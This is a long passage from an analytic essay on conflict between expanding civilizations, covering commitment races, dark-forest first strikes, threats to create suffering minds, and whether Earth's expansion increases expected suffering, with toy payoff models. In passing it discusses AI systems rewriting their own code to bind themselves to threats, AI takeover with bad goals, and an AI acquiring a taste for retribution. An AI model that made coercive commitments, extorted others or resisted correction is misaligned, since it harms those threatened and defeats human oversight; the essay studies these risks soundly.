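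The distinction between deterrence and extortion depends on agreement about who owns what. Suppose two civilizations claim the same galaxy, one because its ships arrived first and the other because the galaxy is closer to its home. Each orders the other to leave or be attacked. Each can honestly believe that it is deterring a theft and that the other is committing extortion. Humans often settle such questions by custom or law, but civilizations that had never met would share neither.

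### Committing first

If a binding threat can win concessions, so can a binding refusal to make any, so both sides want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes such a race among agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, ignoring how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and can't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation.

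The border dispute can work the same way. Suppose each side can either commit to fighting unless it gets 60 of the 100, or stay flexible and take whatever the other leaves. If both stay flexible, they split the region evenly. The table shows what A and B receive, in that order.

| | B commits to 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 60 | 35, 35 (war) | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

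Each side does better to commit if it thinks the chance that the other has committed is less than two-thirds. In one equilibrium, each side commits with a probability of two-thirds, and war breaks out 44% of the time. In two other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always yields, which avoids war, but two strangers would need some way to know which of them was supposed to yield.

Making war worse for both sides doesn't reliably solve this. If fighting were worth only 5 to each side instead of 35, the same demand for 60 would lead to war about 5% of the time. But the wider bargaining range would also let each side demand 90. In the equilibrium with that demand, war breaks out 79% of the time, because a side that yields gets only 10, hardly more than it would get by fighting. These percentages come from a toy game with arbitrary demands and aren't forecasts, but the game shows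 that the advantage of defence, which makes conquest unattractive, also leaves more for two stubborn civilizations to fight over.

Kokotajlo points out that the race to commit depends on whether a side commits before or after it learns what the other has done, not on clock time. If a civilization studies its neighbour first and finds that the neighbour has already committed, it will have to adapt. Each civilization therefore has a reason to settle its policy before it looks, perhaps hundreds of millions of years before contact, when it knows least about whom it will meet.

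Two civilizations could make this mistake while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different rules. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose there are 100 galaxies to share, system A can use all of them, system B can use only 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash rule gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, they go to war over about 17 galaxies, and each regards the other as the bully.

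Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats might be more common among advanced AI systems than among people. A machine can bind itself by changing its own code, and may be able to prove it has done so. Some machines may be harder to retaliate against, and they may care less about reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. He grants that agents have a reason to think longer before committing, but he expects the pressure to commit early to outweigh it too soon.

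People who think the problem is easy have had trouble proving it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could avoid the race by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

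### Striking before the other side can

A more drastic answer to uncertainty is to destroy the other side on discovery. This is the *dark forest* argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin in which every civilization is a hunter who shoots whatever it finds. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) gives two premises for it. The first is that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and distance makes it hard to ask. The second is that a weak civilization may suddenly become strong enough to be dangerous. Naudé then describes a game in which an alien civilization hears a signal from Earth and must decide whether to strike. Striking removes a possible future danger, while waiting gives Earth the chance to strike instead, so in this game the alien civilization should strike.

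The game assumes that a strike brings the attacker no losses, always works and never provokes retaliation. Without these assumptions, striking can be the worse choice. Suppose a civilization values its own survival at 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour will one day destroy it, an expected loss of 10. If it strikes, it loses 1, and if the strike fails, it loses another 60 in the war that follows. Striking is then better only if it works more than 85% of the time. A strike on a single planet might be that reliable, but a civilization that holds 100,000 galaxies would survive any first strike and know that it had an enemy.

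Other civilizations might also see a strike. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, compared sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assumed a known set of players. His own model allows for others that the deciding agent hasn't seen, who might attack it, help it or attack its target. In one example, an agent faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is sure to remain better, whatever the unseen parties might do, only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5%. Over two hundred further steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

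Dam's result isn't an argument for peace, since the limit for doing nothing is also below one half. He also constructs a case in which a strike protects the striker because it attracts a weak attacker that displaces a stronger one. The limit rises if unseen parties are too far away to reply soon, as they might be between galaxies, but nobody can be certain that none is closer. A strong case for striking first therefore requires some knowledge of who else is there. Dam reports that Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful about having many unseen neighbours. They argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many others and that something keeps them from attacking each other.

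Dark forest reasoning is most relevant to civilizations while they are small, because an expanding civilization that changes its galaxies can't hide, and its neighbours can't destroy it in one blow. Fear could still push civilizations towards each other. Naudé quotes Miller and Felton (2017), who suggest that even a peaceful species might colonize its neighbourhood as a precaution against more aggressive ones. Fast ships add to the fear because they give little warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel travelling so close to light speed that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does, and treats such surprises as a motive for hiding or for sending probes to destroy possible enemies first.

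### Strangers with time to prepare

Human rivals share a biology and usually a rough sense of what counts as an outrage, but civilizations of separate origin might have only mathematics and physics in common. Those could still suggest some obvious settlements, such as a border halfway between two territories or ownership by whoever arrived first. Which one seems obvious would depend on the civilization, as the dispute over the 17 galaxies shows. Neither side would know how the other makes decisions or whether it responds to threats, so one might threaten a civilization that never gives in.

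They would also meet in many places at once. If two civilizations start a billion light years apart and expand at 0.8c, their territories first touch at a point, then along a disc that widens as both keep growing. News of the first meeting, sent along the border at light speed, would take about 2.2 billion years to catch up with the edge of the disc, ignoring the expansion of space and any other neighbours. If all the settlers follow the same rules, a mistake in those rules repeats along the whole border. If they follow different rules, a fight is more likely to start somewhere, though a truce elsewhere might survive it.

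Other differences make contact safer. It is probably hundreds of millions of years away, which leaves plenty of time to study bargaining. But that time helps only if nobody commits to a policy too early, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's report on grabby aliens, the first powerful AI systems may lock in their values, decision-making methods and commitments.

According to Sandberg, nearly equal technology, flat borders, a defender's advantage and the threat to destroy territory before an invader can use it would all discourage war. He doubts that mutually assured destruction works at very large scales. If he is right, deterrence is weaker, but neither side can wipe out the other. Fearon's gunslingers can't learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, because the first betrayal kills. Two civilizations with thousands of galaxies each would survive a betrayal at the border and could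 respond to it, so they could build cooperation there over many small exchanges.

Machines might also be able to inspect each other. If each side could read the other's decision rules and confirm that they were in use, hidden intentions would matter much less and promises would be easier to trust. But it is much harder to confirm that a whole civilization follows the rules that one of its machines displays at the frontier. The same proof would also make threats credible, which is one of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting more of them.

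No source gives a well-founded probability that contact would lead to war or threats. Cook modelled conflict between expanding civilizations for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but he made the probability of conflict an input that the reader could vary, and he described the case as contrived. Fearon explains how rational sides can end up at war, but he agrees that his mechanisms don't predict when it will happen. Human history is a poor guide to how parties with no common ancestor would behave in a setting that favours defence so heavily.

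The risk of conflict also grows with the number of neighbours. If a civilization eventually borders a dozen others and each meeting has an independent 5% chance of going badly, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Conquest between prepared equals seems the least likely cause. Incompatible commitments and threats are harder to dismiss, because they don't require anyone to gain from fighting. Any estimate of the chance that a given meeting produces them, whether 1% or 50%, is a matter of judgement.

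## How conflict would turn into suffering

A war between galaxies could destroy almost everything and still cause little suffering. If machines without feelings fought over uninhabited stars, nobody would be hurt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's report on grabby aliens considers the collapse of empty space, which a civilization might trigger by accident or as a scorched-earth policy in a war. With one set of inputs, if one young civilization in a thousand triggered one, the collapse would eventually consume about half the universe, instantly killing everyone in its path.

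For conflict to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, someone must create or maintain enormous numbers of suffering minds, and must have a reason to do so because of the conflict. Creating that many would be easiest if computers can run minds that suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide to s-risks, some theories of consciousness allow this, but philosophers dispute it. If it is possible, it could take very few resources. Cook cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could run 10^29 human lives per second. At that rate, 10^−17 of the supercluster's resources could run a trillion lives in one second, about ten times as many as all the humans who have ever lived.

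### Threats against a compassionate neighbour

If a civilization cares about suffering wherever it happens, a neighbour can threaten to create suffering minds in the neighbour's own territory. The distances and the difficulty of braking that protect galaxies from invasion don't protect against such threats, because the neighbour only has to send a message.

In the earlier example of extortion, A demanded 30 and would lose 5 by carrying out its threat, so it gained on average if B gave in more than one time in seven. If A loses only 0.01 by creating suffering minds, it gains on average if B gives in more than about one time in 3,000. A could then profit from threats that nearly always fail, and it would cause suffering each time it carried one out. Two civilizations that were both indifferent to suffering would have no reason to threaten each other this way.

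For civilization A to threaten civilization B with suffering, A must know that B cares about suffering and which minds B believes can suffer. A might learn this from B's messages, but probably not by observing B through a telescope. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, an essay on a personal website, dismisses deliberate torture as an "anthropocentric" scenario for encounters between truly foreign forms of life. That is a good argument against expecting cruel aliens, but a civilization could threaten torture without being cruel. The argument applies better to what A would know, because aliens that feel nothing like pain might never think of using it, and might threaten to burn galaxies instead.

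The threat's main weakness is that A may be unable to prove the suffering is real. B may be millions of light years away, and A could fake any recording it sent. If B can't tell real suffering from a fake, A has no reason to create real suffering. A can partly make up for B's doubts by threatening more harm. In the example, B should give in if it is more than 75% sure that A will carry out a harm of 40. If A can threaten a hundred times as much harm with few extra resources, B should give in if it is more than 0.75% sure. But a successful bluff takes B's resources without making anyone suffer. A has to create real victims only if B can inspect A's computers and both sides agree on which computations involve pain.

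### Carrying out a threat

A threat creates victims only if it fails and the threatener carries it out, which by then no longer benefits the threatener. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, AI systems have an incentive to avoid this outcome, since it leaves everyone worse off. They might carry out the threat anyway because they had committed themselves in advance or wanted a reputation for keeping their word.

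A punishment builds a reputation only if others learn of it. A neighbour 100 million light years away would learn of it 100 million years later. That might still be useful to a civilization that expected to deal with a dozen neighbours over billions of years, but those neighbours would have the same difficulty telling real suffering from fake. A machine that had rewritten its own code to carry out the threat would do so even if no one else would ever learn of it.

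Even a binding commitment might not last. Suppose A has promised to make billions of minds suffer for a million years. In each of those years, both sides would prefer a deal that ended it, because B would give up something to stop the suffering and A would save the resources it uses to inflict it. Fearon's puzzle about war therefore comes up again every year. A can prevent such deals by binding itself never to renegotiate. It has a reason to do so, because B is less likely to give in at the start if it expects that a small concession later would end the suffering. The worst outcomes require a threatener that can make this second commitment and a target that refuses to give in anyway.

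### Workers, soldiers and simulations

The war effort itself could also cause suffering that nobody wants. Baumann points out that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that negative signals may also help artificial minds learn. A civilization might use artificial minds that suffer in its factories and weapons because they learn faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide compares this to slavery, where most slaveholders wanted labour rather than suffering but gave their victims too little moral weight. It adds that nobody knows how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all.

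If it were easy to design workers that don't suffer, even a civilization with little compassion might do it. An advanced civilization would have millions of years to find such designs, and workers in constant distress may not be the most productive. This is a strong reason to doubt that suffering workers would be common. War weakens it somewhat, because a side that fears defeat will put fewer resources into its workers' welfare.

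Civilizations could also begin a war effort without any enemy. Hanson worried that they would arm for borders they had not yet reached. If they used suffering workers to arm themselves, that suffering would occur even if they had no neighbours, so estimates of how often civilizations meet would not put an upper bound on it.

Simulations are a more specific worry. The guide describes civilizations that simulate the evolution of other kinds of life to predict how their neighbours will behave and avoid harmful interactions with them. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, many generations of simulated animals would suffer as they starved or were eaten. The civilizations running them might leave this suffering in place to keep the results accurate. Even peaceful civilizations could have a reason to run such simulations, since they would need to know whom they were dealing with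 to make a fair offer.

The demand for such simulations probably has a limit. If a civilization wanted to know what share of others keep their treaties, it could estimate this to within about one percentage point from 10,000 simulated histories, and further runs would add little. Simpler models that don't simulate any animals might also be enough. But if each run contained as much suffering as Earth's own history, the total would be 10,000 times that amount, which is enough for an s-risk by most definitions. This route doesn't depend on threats or hatred, but it does assume that useful predictions need this much detail and that such detailed simulations can suffer, and neither claim is proven.

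### Retribution

Some people want wrongdoers to suffer more than is needed to deter others, and Baumann expects war to strengthen this desire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide adds that AI systems could acquire a preference for harming those who have wronged them, either through training or by imitating people. The difficulty of verifying suffering weakens threats, but it wouldn't restrain a vengeful civilization, which wants its enemies to suffer for its own satisfaction and doesn't have to prove that they do.

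A vengeful civilization would need victims. It could use prisoners from the few galaxies that both sides had settled, or simulated copies of its enemies. Accurate copies would require detailed knowledge of how the enemies' minds work, but the civilization might accept crude ones.

Vengeance may also take forms other than inflicting suffering. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, distinguishes sadism, an intrinsic preference for more suffering, from spite, a desire to frustrate what others want. This definition of sadism includes wanting someone to suffer because they deserve it. A spiteful civilization could be satisfied with wrecking its enemy's galaxies. Buhler adds that spite can be useful, because others are less likely to bully an agent that will take revenge even when doing so harms itself.

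Buhler considers it very unlikely, by default, that any agent would create astronomical amounts of suffering out of sadism. For revenge to cause suffering on that scale, a civilization would have to keep its desire for revenge through millions of years of change, apply it to beings unlike itself, and want far more punishment than any in human history. Retribution seems less likely than threats to cause suffering, but harder to stop by negotiation, because the punisher wants the suffering itself.

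A civilization that cares about suffering could also cause it by mistake. The guide describes near misses, in which an AI system has almost the right goals but with one crucial error. In 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid responses that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as it could. A similar error in a machine meant to prevent suffering could be disastrous. Contact would contribute only if it made the error more likely, for example because a civilization hurried to build its defences or an enemy sabotaged them.

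### Cook's model of all-out war

The Center on Long-Term Risk's report includes a toy model of how the prospect of war should affect wagers on the existence of neighbours. With probability p, every expanding civilization keeps to its own territory. Otherwise, they all fight for everything they could reach. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to its territory. The winner gets all the space it could have reached without rivals, and the losers get nothing.

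Let H be the share of the affectable universe that Earth's descendants would hold in peace, M the share they would hold if nobody else existed, and F the fraction of all space that civilizations eventually occupy. A total utilitarian then values each copy of our decision in proportion to

pH + (1 − p) × (H/F) × M.

Suppose fifty equal civilizations fill the affectable universe and expand at 0.8c. Each holds 2%, so H is 0.02 and F is 1. Without rivals, Earth's descendants could reach 0.8³, or about 51%, of the affectable universe, so M is 0.51. Peace is worth 0.02, and war 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01. War roughly halves the expected value because the winner can't reach everything the losers held.

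The formula shows why Cook found that a high enough probability of war leads total utilitarians to act as if they were alone. H/F is the share of occupied space that Earth's descendants hold, which average utilitarians care about in his other calculations. If war is certain, total utilitarians therefore make nearly the same bet as average utilitarians, who should usually bet on being alone.

But H/F can't be a probability of winning when civilizations are rare. If there is one civilization for every hundred regions the size of the affectable universe, and each civilization expands at 0.8c, then F is about 0.005 and H is 0.51, so H/F is about 100. If we cap H/F at 1, war at this expansion speed can at most double the weight of empty worlds relative to crowded ones. A total utilitarian whose best bet was a 0.2% chance of being alone would raise it only to about 0.4%. To reach 50%, war would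 also have to destroy more than 99% of what the winner gained. Unless war is that destructive, Cook's result depends on letting H/F exceed 1 in nearly empty universes.

### Why preventing suffering can reverse the bet

Cook applied his model only to total and average utilitarians, but it can be adapted for someone whose main goal is to prevent suffering. Territory is then important only for the suffering that could happen there and that today's choices could prevent. Let u be the amount of preventable suffering per unit of territory in peacetime, and k the additional amount that a war would cause. Each copy of the decision has a weight of

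H × (u + (1 − p) × k).

In a world without neighbours, the weight is M × u, because there is nobody to fight. A higher probability of war lowers the weight of crowded worlds for a total utilitarian but raises it here, as long as k is positive.

This doesn't mean that people focused on suffering should always act as if other civilizations exist. In the example with fifty civilizations and an even chance of war, a crowded world has the same weight per copy as an empty one when k is about 49 times u. If most preventable suffering would happen anyway, such as the mistreatment of digital workers, the empty world has more weight per copy because Earth's descendants hold more territory there. Crowded worlds may contain more copies of us, which would lower the required ratio. A war that only destroyed things would make k negative, since nobody could suffer in the places it destroyed.

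The result also depends on the decision it informs. For someone deciding whether to study bargaining with aliens, u is irrelevant and worlds without neighbours get no weight, because that research affects only what happens between civilizations. For someone deciding how to treat digital minds in our own civilization, u could matter far more than k.

### Multiplying it out

The expected amount of suffering is the probability of the whole chain multiplied by the amount of suffering if it happens. The table shows this calculation for two sets of inputs, all invented except the estimate of 10^29 lives per second. The amount of suffering is that estimate multiplied by the share of one supercluster's resources devoted to suffering minds and by the number of seconds they run.

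| | Cautious inputs | Alarming inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's descendants expand | 10% | 50% |
| Other expanding civilizations are within reach | 25% | 50% |
| The two meet | 90% | 90% |
| War or threats follow | 5% | 50% |
| These cause suffering on a vast scale | 1% | 30% |
| **Probability of the whole chain** | **0.001%** | **3.4%** |
| Share of resources spent on suffering minds | 10^−20 | 10^−6 |
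| Duration | 1 year | 1 million years |
| **Lives of suffering if it happens** | **3 × 10^16** | **3 × 10^36** |
| **Expected lives of suffering** | **4 × 10^11** | **10^35** |

The alarming total is about 3 × 10^23 times the cautious one. The five probabilities together account for a factor of only 3,000, and the remaining factor of 10^20 comes from the amount of suffering, mostly from the share of resources devoted to it. The probability that conflict causes vast suffering at all differs the most of the five, by a factor of 30.

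The cautious total is a few times the number of humans who have ever lived, and even that may be too high. Any estimate of the probability that conflict causes vast suffering has to account for the chance that computers can't host suffering minds. The guide also gives general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering.

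Even someone who gave the alarming inputs a one-in-a-billion chance of being right would expect about 10^26 lives of suffering, hundreds of trillions of times the cautious total. Their expected value would then depend almost entirely on the scenario they find least believable. Danaher objected that Torres let the size of a catastrophe make up for weak steps in the argument, and that objection applies fully to this calculation. The calculation is more useful for choosing what to investigate. Better estimates of how often civilizations meet would change the total by a factor of ten or so. Learning whether computers can host suffering minds, and whether a civilization could prove to a distant one that it had created such minds, could change the total by many orders of magnitude.

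## Whether Earth's expansion makes the total worse

These totals include all the suffering that would follow if Earth's descendants expanded and met another civilization. They leave out the suffering that would occur if Earth's descendants stayed home. In that case, other expanding civilizations would settle much of the same space and meet each other there. Expansion makes the total worse only if it causes more suffering than it prevents.

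### Counting borders

Suppose Earth's descendants hold a hexagonal territory in a two-dimensional universe, surrounded by six equal neighbours. Earth's civilization borders all six, and adjacent neighbours border each other, which makes twelve borders. Without Earth's civilization, six of those borders disappear, and the neighbours expand into the gap until they meet. If the arrangement is perfectly regular, they all meet at the centre, and the borders inside the gap are as long in total as the ones that disappeared. With any slight irregularity, three pairs of neighbours that had never touched now share a border, so the number of borders falls from twelve to nine.

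The result is similar in three dimensions. If civilizations start at random points at the same time and expand at the same speed, each has about 15.5 neighbours on average. Two civilizations share each border, so there are about 7.8 borders for every civilization. Removing one civilization eliminates about 15.5 borders but should lower the total by only about 7.8, so its neighbours must form about 7.8 new borders among themselves. New borders replace an even larger share of the lost area, about five-sixths of what Earth's civilization had shared, because the total border area in a given volume grows only with the cube root of the number of civilizations.

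If war is equally likely at every meeting, Earth's expansion adds wars, but only half as many as its descendants take part in, because they also keep some neighbours from meeting each other. Expansion would reduce the number of wars only if Earth's descendants made their own meetings less than half as likely to lead to war as the meetings they prevented.

Where civilizations are sparse, fewer of the meetings Earth avoids by staying at home are replaced by meetings between other civilizations. If Earth has a single neighbour, staying at home prevents the only meeting. If it has two on opposite sides, staying at home replaces two meetings with one between the neighbours, or prevents both if the neighbours are too far apart to reach each other.

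### How much of the space others would take

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) estimates how much of Earth's potential territory other civilizations would settle. Finnveden started from the fact that no civilization has reached the Milky Way, although about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets were near enough and old enough to have produced one that could. This rules out high rates of expanding civilizations, while the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the highest rate the evidence allows. Combining the two gives a median of about four expanding civilizations for every 10^17 Earth-like planets. Finnveden then simulated a region of roughly 400 billion galaxies, with every civilization spreading at 0.8c.

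At the median rate, Earth's descendants would be the first to reach only 0.5% of the space accessible to them, and other civilizations would eventually reach nearly all of that 0.5%. At lower rates, Earth's descendants would be first to a much larger share, so the average over all rates is about 5%. Other civilizations would already hold the remaining 95%.

Finnveden writes in his summary that, of the 5% of reachable space that Earth's descendants would reach first, other civilizations would eventually reach around 70% and the other 30% would have stayed empty. His main simulation gives 64% and 36%. As shares of all reachable space, Earth's descendants would be first to 4.7%, and without them other civilizations would take 3.0% and leave 1.7% empty. About 98% of reachable space would therefore still be settled if Earth's descendants stayed at home.

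The split hardly depends on how fast civilizations travel. If ships are twice as fast, they could have reached us from eight times the volume, so their absence implies that civilizations are eight times rarer, and the two effects cancel. The timing of habitable planets matters more. Others took 49% of the space Earth would have reached first when Finnveden assumed that planets formed early and produced civilizations quickly, and 81% when he assumed the reverse. In a later comment he gave a range of 30% to 95%, and said he was also unsure whether travel between galaxies is possible.

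All this depends on SIA, or on decision theories that lead to the same decisions by counting every copy of the person deciding. Finnveden notes that someone who uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) would keep the prior, under which life may be so rare that most of the space is empty.

### Weighing what Earth adds against what it displaces

Finnveden values Earth's expansion at v − qa per unit of space, where v is the value of Earth's descendants holding that space, a is the value of aliens holding it, and q is the share that aliens would otherwise have taken. Someone who expects both civilizations to do more harm than good should still favour expansion if aliens would be more than 1/q times as harmful as Earth's descendants. Finnveden uses 70% for q, which gives a threshold of 1.4. With 64% the threshold is about 1.6, and across his variants it ranges from 1.2 to 2.

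The formula leaves out conflict. But Finnveden also estimated that about 1.7% of reachable space would have a second claimant only because of Earth. (This is different space from the 1.7% that would otherwise stay empty.) Let h be the suffering that Earth's descendants would cause per unit of space, a now the suffering that aliens would cause, and c the extra suffering where a second claimant leads to conflict. Measured in percentage points of reachable space, expansion changes the total by

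4.7h − 3.0a + 1.7c.

If aliens and Earth's descendants cause equal suffering, the result is 1.7 × (h + c), so expansion makes the total worse. Expansion breaks even when a is about 1.6h + 0.6c. If conflict caused ten times as much suffering as Earth's descendants would cause in the same space in peacetime, aliens would have to be about seven times as harmful as Earth's descendants for expansion to break even.

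### Riché's hypotheses

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, proposes two hypotheses that would together make it nearly irrelevant whether humanity expands. Under the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, people should act as if other civilizations would claim most resources if humanity did not. Under the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, humanity's civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. If both are true, the kind of civilization humanity creates matters much more than whether it creates one. Riché calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis and notes that it conflicts with Bostrom's argument about what is lost by delaying settlement.

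He infers that people who care most about the distant future should give less priority to preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons and more to ensuring that any civilization humanity launches has good values. One of his suggestions is a backup plan in case an AI system takes over with bad goals. Developers could give early systems an aversion to settling space and remove it once they were sure the systems would accept correction.

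Finnveden's results support the first hypothesis for anyone who accepts SIA. But in a reply that Riché quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he finds the alternative quite plausible.

The second hypothesis rests partly on ignorance. If nobody knows how a civilization's ancestry affects its conduct, the best estimate for humanity is the same as for everyone else. Riché adds that reaching space may be so hard that only similar kinds of species do it. But two civilizations could produce the same net value with very different amounts of suffering, if one created great happiness and great misery and the other created little of either. Someone mainly concerned with suffering therefore needs the stronger claim that civilizations produce similar amounts of it.

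### Whether humans would be kinder

Humans are the only known species that might settle space, so arguments about alien values rely on comparisons with other animals and on human history. Tomasik, in passages that Riché collects, thinks humans are unusually compassionate for an animal. A random replacement might be kinder, as bonobos perhaps would be, but it might also resemble chimpanzees or killer whales. Tomasik recognizes a bias in this comparison, since humans ask about compassion because they value it highly, while another species would probably rank something else higher.

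Another argument is that a species has to cooperate to reach space, so any aliens we met would be fairly peaceful. Tomasik replies that a species could also keep order through authoritarian rule or through strong, exclusive loyalty to its own group, neither of which would make it kind to outsiders.

In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni weighed the growth of moral concern from tribes to all humans, and partly to animals, against the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries, and humans' tendency, unusual among primates, to plan attacks. Aliens might have about as much concern for others as we do if it evolved as a by-product of cooperation, but less if it depends on particular human cultures.

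Aliens less compassionate than Earth's descendants might still cause less suffering. Their machines might be so unlike animal brains that they feel nothing, whereas Earth's descendants would probably build minds modelled on their own. A civilization that cared only about something like prime numbers would have no reason to create happy minds, and little reason to create miserable ones. These possibilities make it hard to defend any particular ratio between h and a, including 1.6, the ratio at which expansion leaves the total unchanged if there is no conflict.

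### Competition for space

Buhler argued in 2023 that competition would favour civilizations that care little about suffering. He compares a group that values happiness and wants to avoid causing suffering with one that values only happiness. Each step of expansion risks creating suffering, for example in the minds that do the work, so the first group has to stop and take precautions. The second can expand as fast as possible and ends up with more space. Buhler calls this the Upside-focused Colonist Curse. He thinks it would operate both between civilizations and among groups within one, so the largest civilizations would care little about suffering whether they began on Earth or elsewhere.

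Buhler argues that a careful group can't expand first and leave all its precautions for later. A civilization has to work out how to deal with neighbours before it meets them, and decide whether to allow its workers to suffer before it uses them to expand.

How much this matters depends on whether the competition is between civilizations or within one. Suppose two civilizations start a billion light years apart and expand at 0.8c, but one waits ten million years to prepare. At contact, its frontier is 496 million light years from home instead of 500 million. If it faces similar neighbours on every side, it loses about 2.4% of its volume, so one long period of reflection makes little difference. But suppose one group within a civilization expands 1% more slowly than another because it is more careful. After 625 million years it is five million light years behind, twice the distance to Andromeda,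 and the faster group has already taken every galaxy in front of it. Buhler's argument is therefore strong if, as Hanson and colleagues expect, nobody controls the groups at the frontier, but weak if a civilization settles its values before launch and can enforce them.

Another objection draws on the physicist David Deutsch's argument that long-term growth in knowledge requires tolerance and openness to criticism. A society with both would presumably also correct its moral errors. Factory farming is a counterexample so far, since it spread during the fastest growth of scientific knowledge in history. Buhler himself is very unsure how strong the selection would be.

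If Buhler is right, Earth's descendants would be about as indifferent to suffering as the aliens they displaced, and expansion would lose the main advantage people claim for it. But there would be fewer compassionate civilizations to threaten, so meetings between civilizations might cause less suffering. Other sources of suffering would remain, such as the use of workers that nobody bothers to protect.

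### The debate over preventing extinction

Human extinction would leave space to others, just as staying on Earth would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), argue that people who expect humanity's future to be bad should be less opposed to preventing extinction once they consider who would settle space instead. Another species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might arrive, and either would probably share fewer of our values.

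Invented numbers make their reasoning easier to follow. A pessimist thinks humans in space would produce 40 units of value and 60 of suffering, a net loss of 20. Others would produce half as much in total, with half the ratio of value to suffering, so 12.5 units of value and 37.5 of suffering, a net loss of 25. If there is an even chance that others would settle the space after human extinction, extinction has an expected loss of 12.5, and preventing it makes things worse by 7.5 instead of 20. For an optimist who expects 60 units of value and 40 of suffering from humans, the same assumptions change the gain from preventing extinction much less, from 20 to about 24. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the possibility of other settlers should make an undecided person more favourable to preventing extinction.

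Someone who counts only suffering gets a different answer from the same numbers. Humans would cause 60 units of suffering, and others would cause 37.5 if they came at all. Because their ratio is worse, others would cause more suffering than humans if they produced more than 80% as much in total. The example assumes they produce half as much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect alien futures to contain less of anything we care about.

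DiGiovanni replied that if human expansion is bad, preventing extinction reduces suffering only if others would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the chance that they would settle the space. With an even chance, they would have to be more than twice as bad. He thinks even this is too generous to humanity's case, because later arrivals would reach less space. A successor species might need millions of years to evolve on Earth, but that delay hardly matters, since a launch 100 million years from now could still reach about 98% of the volume that one today could. Aliens might need billions of years, which could reduce their reach a great deal. Finnveden calculates that a civilization that arises in ten billion years will be able to reach only 15% of the volume we can.

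They also disagreed about whether Earth's descendants would relieve more suffering than they deliberately caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that the universe may already contain suffering that Earth's descendants could relieve. They guessed that there is a 20% chance of this, that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relief, and that future people would spend 40 times as much on helping as on harming. On those guesses, expansion relieves about twice as much suffering as it creates through deliberate harm. They called this an upper bound, since the existing suffering might run out. DiGiovanni thought that the highest defensible ratio of helping to harming was ten to one, partly because people who wanted to help might spread life, and suffering with it. At that ratio, expansion creates about twice as much suffering as it relieves. The break-even ratio is 20 to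 one, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

DiGiovanni concluded that preventing extinction isn't clearly good for people focused on suffering, and that they should work on improving the future instead. He firmly rejected trying to make extinction more likely, because that would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, violate other people's values, and could cause catastrophes that make the survivors crueller. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued that, regardless of aliens, most work against extinction promotes international cooperation and stability. DiGiovanni accepted that this is valuable but thought people could promote it directly. The two sides mainly disagree about priorities, and neither supports making extinction more likely.

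### Holding space and attracting threats

If Earth's descendants remained compassionate, they could keep suffering out of their own territory and reduce it elsewhere. Finnveden gives the example of a neighbour that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer. Earth's descendants could offer it something in exchange for using some equivalent of anaesthetic, and both sides would gain.

But a neighbour could use the same concern to extort concessions, by threatening to create minds that suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognize that blackmail is most likely where altruistic and indifferent civilizations coexist. They expect it to use few resources, because carrying out threats is bad for everyone. Even a few resources could produce a lot of suffering, though, since a mind designed to suffer might suffer far more than one designed to work.

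Suppose that by holding their territory, Earth's descendants prevent one unit of suffering per unit of resources there, and that minds designed to suffer contain a thousand units of suffering per unit of resources. Earth's descendants have six neighbours of equal size, each with a 1% chance of carrying out a threat to create such minds. The expected harm from threats then equals the suffering prevented if each neighbour that carries out a threat spends about 1.7% of its resources on it. If minds designed to suffer contained a million units, 0.0017% would be enough. These inputs are arbitrary, but the result depends heavily on the intensity of deliberate suffering, which nobody can yet estimate.

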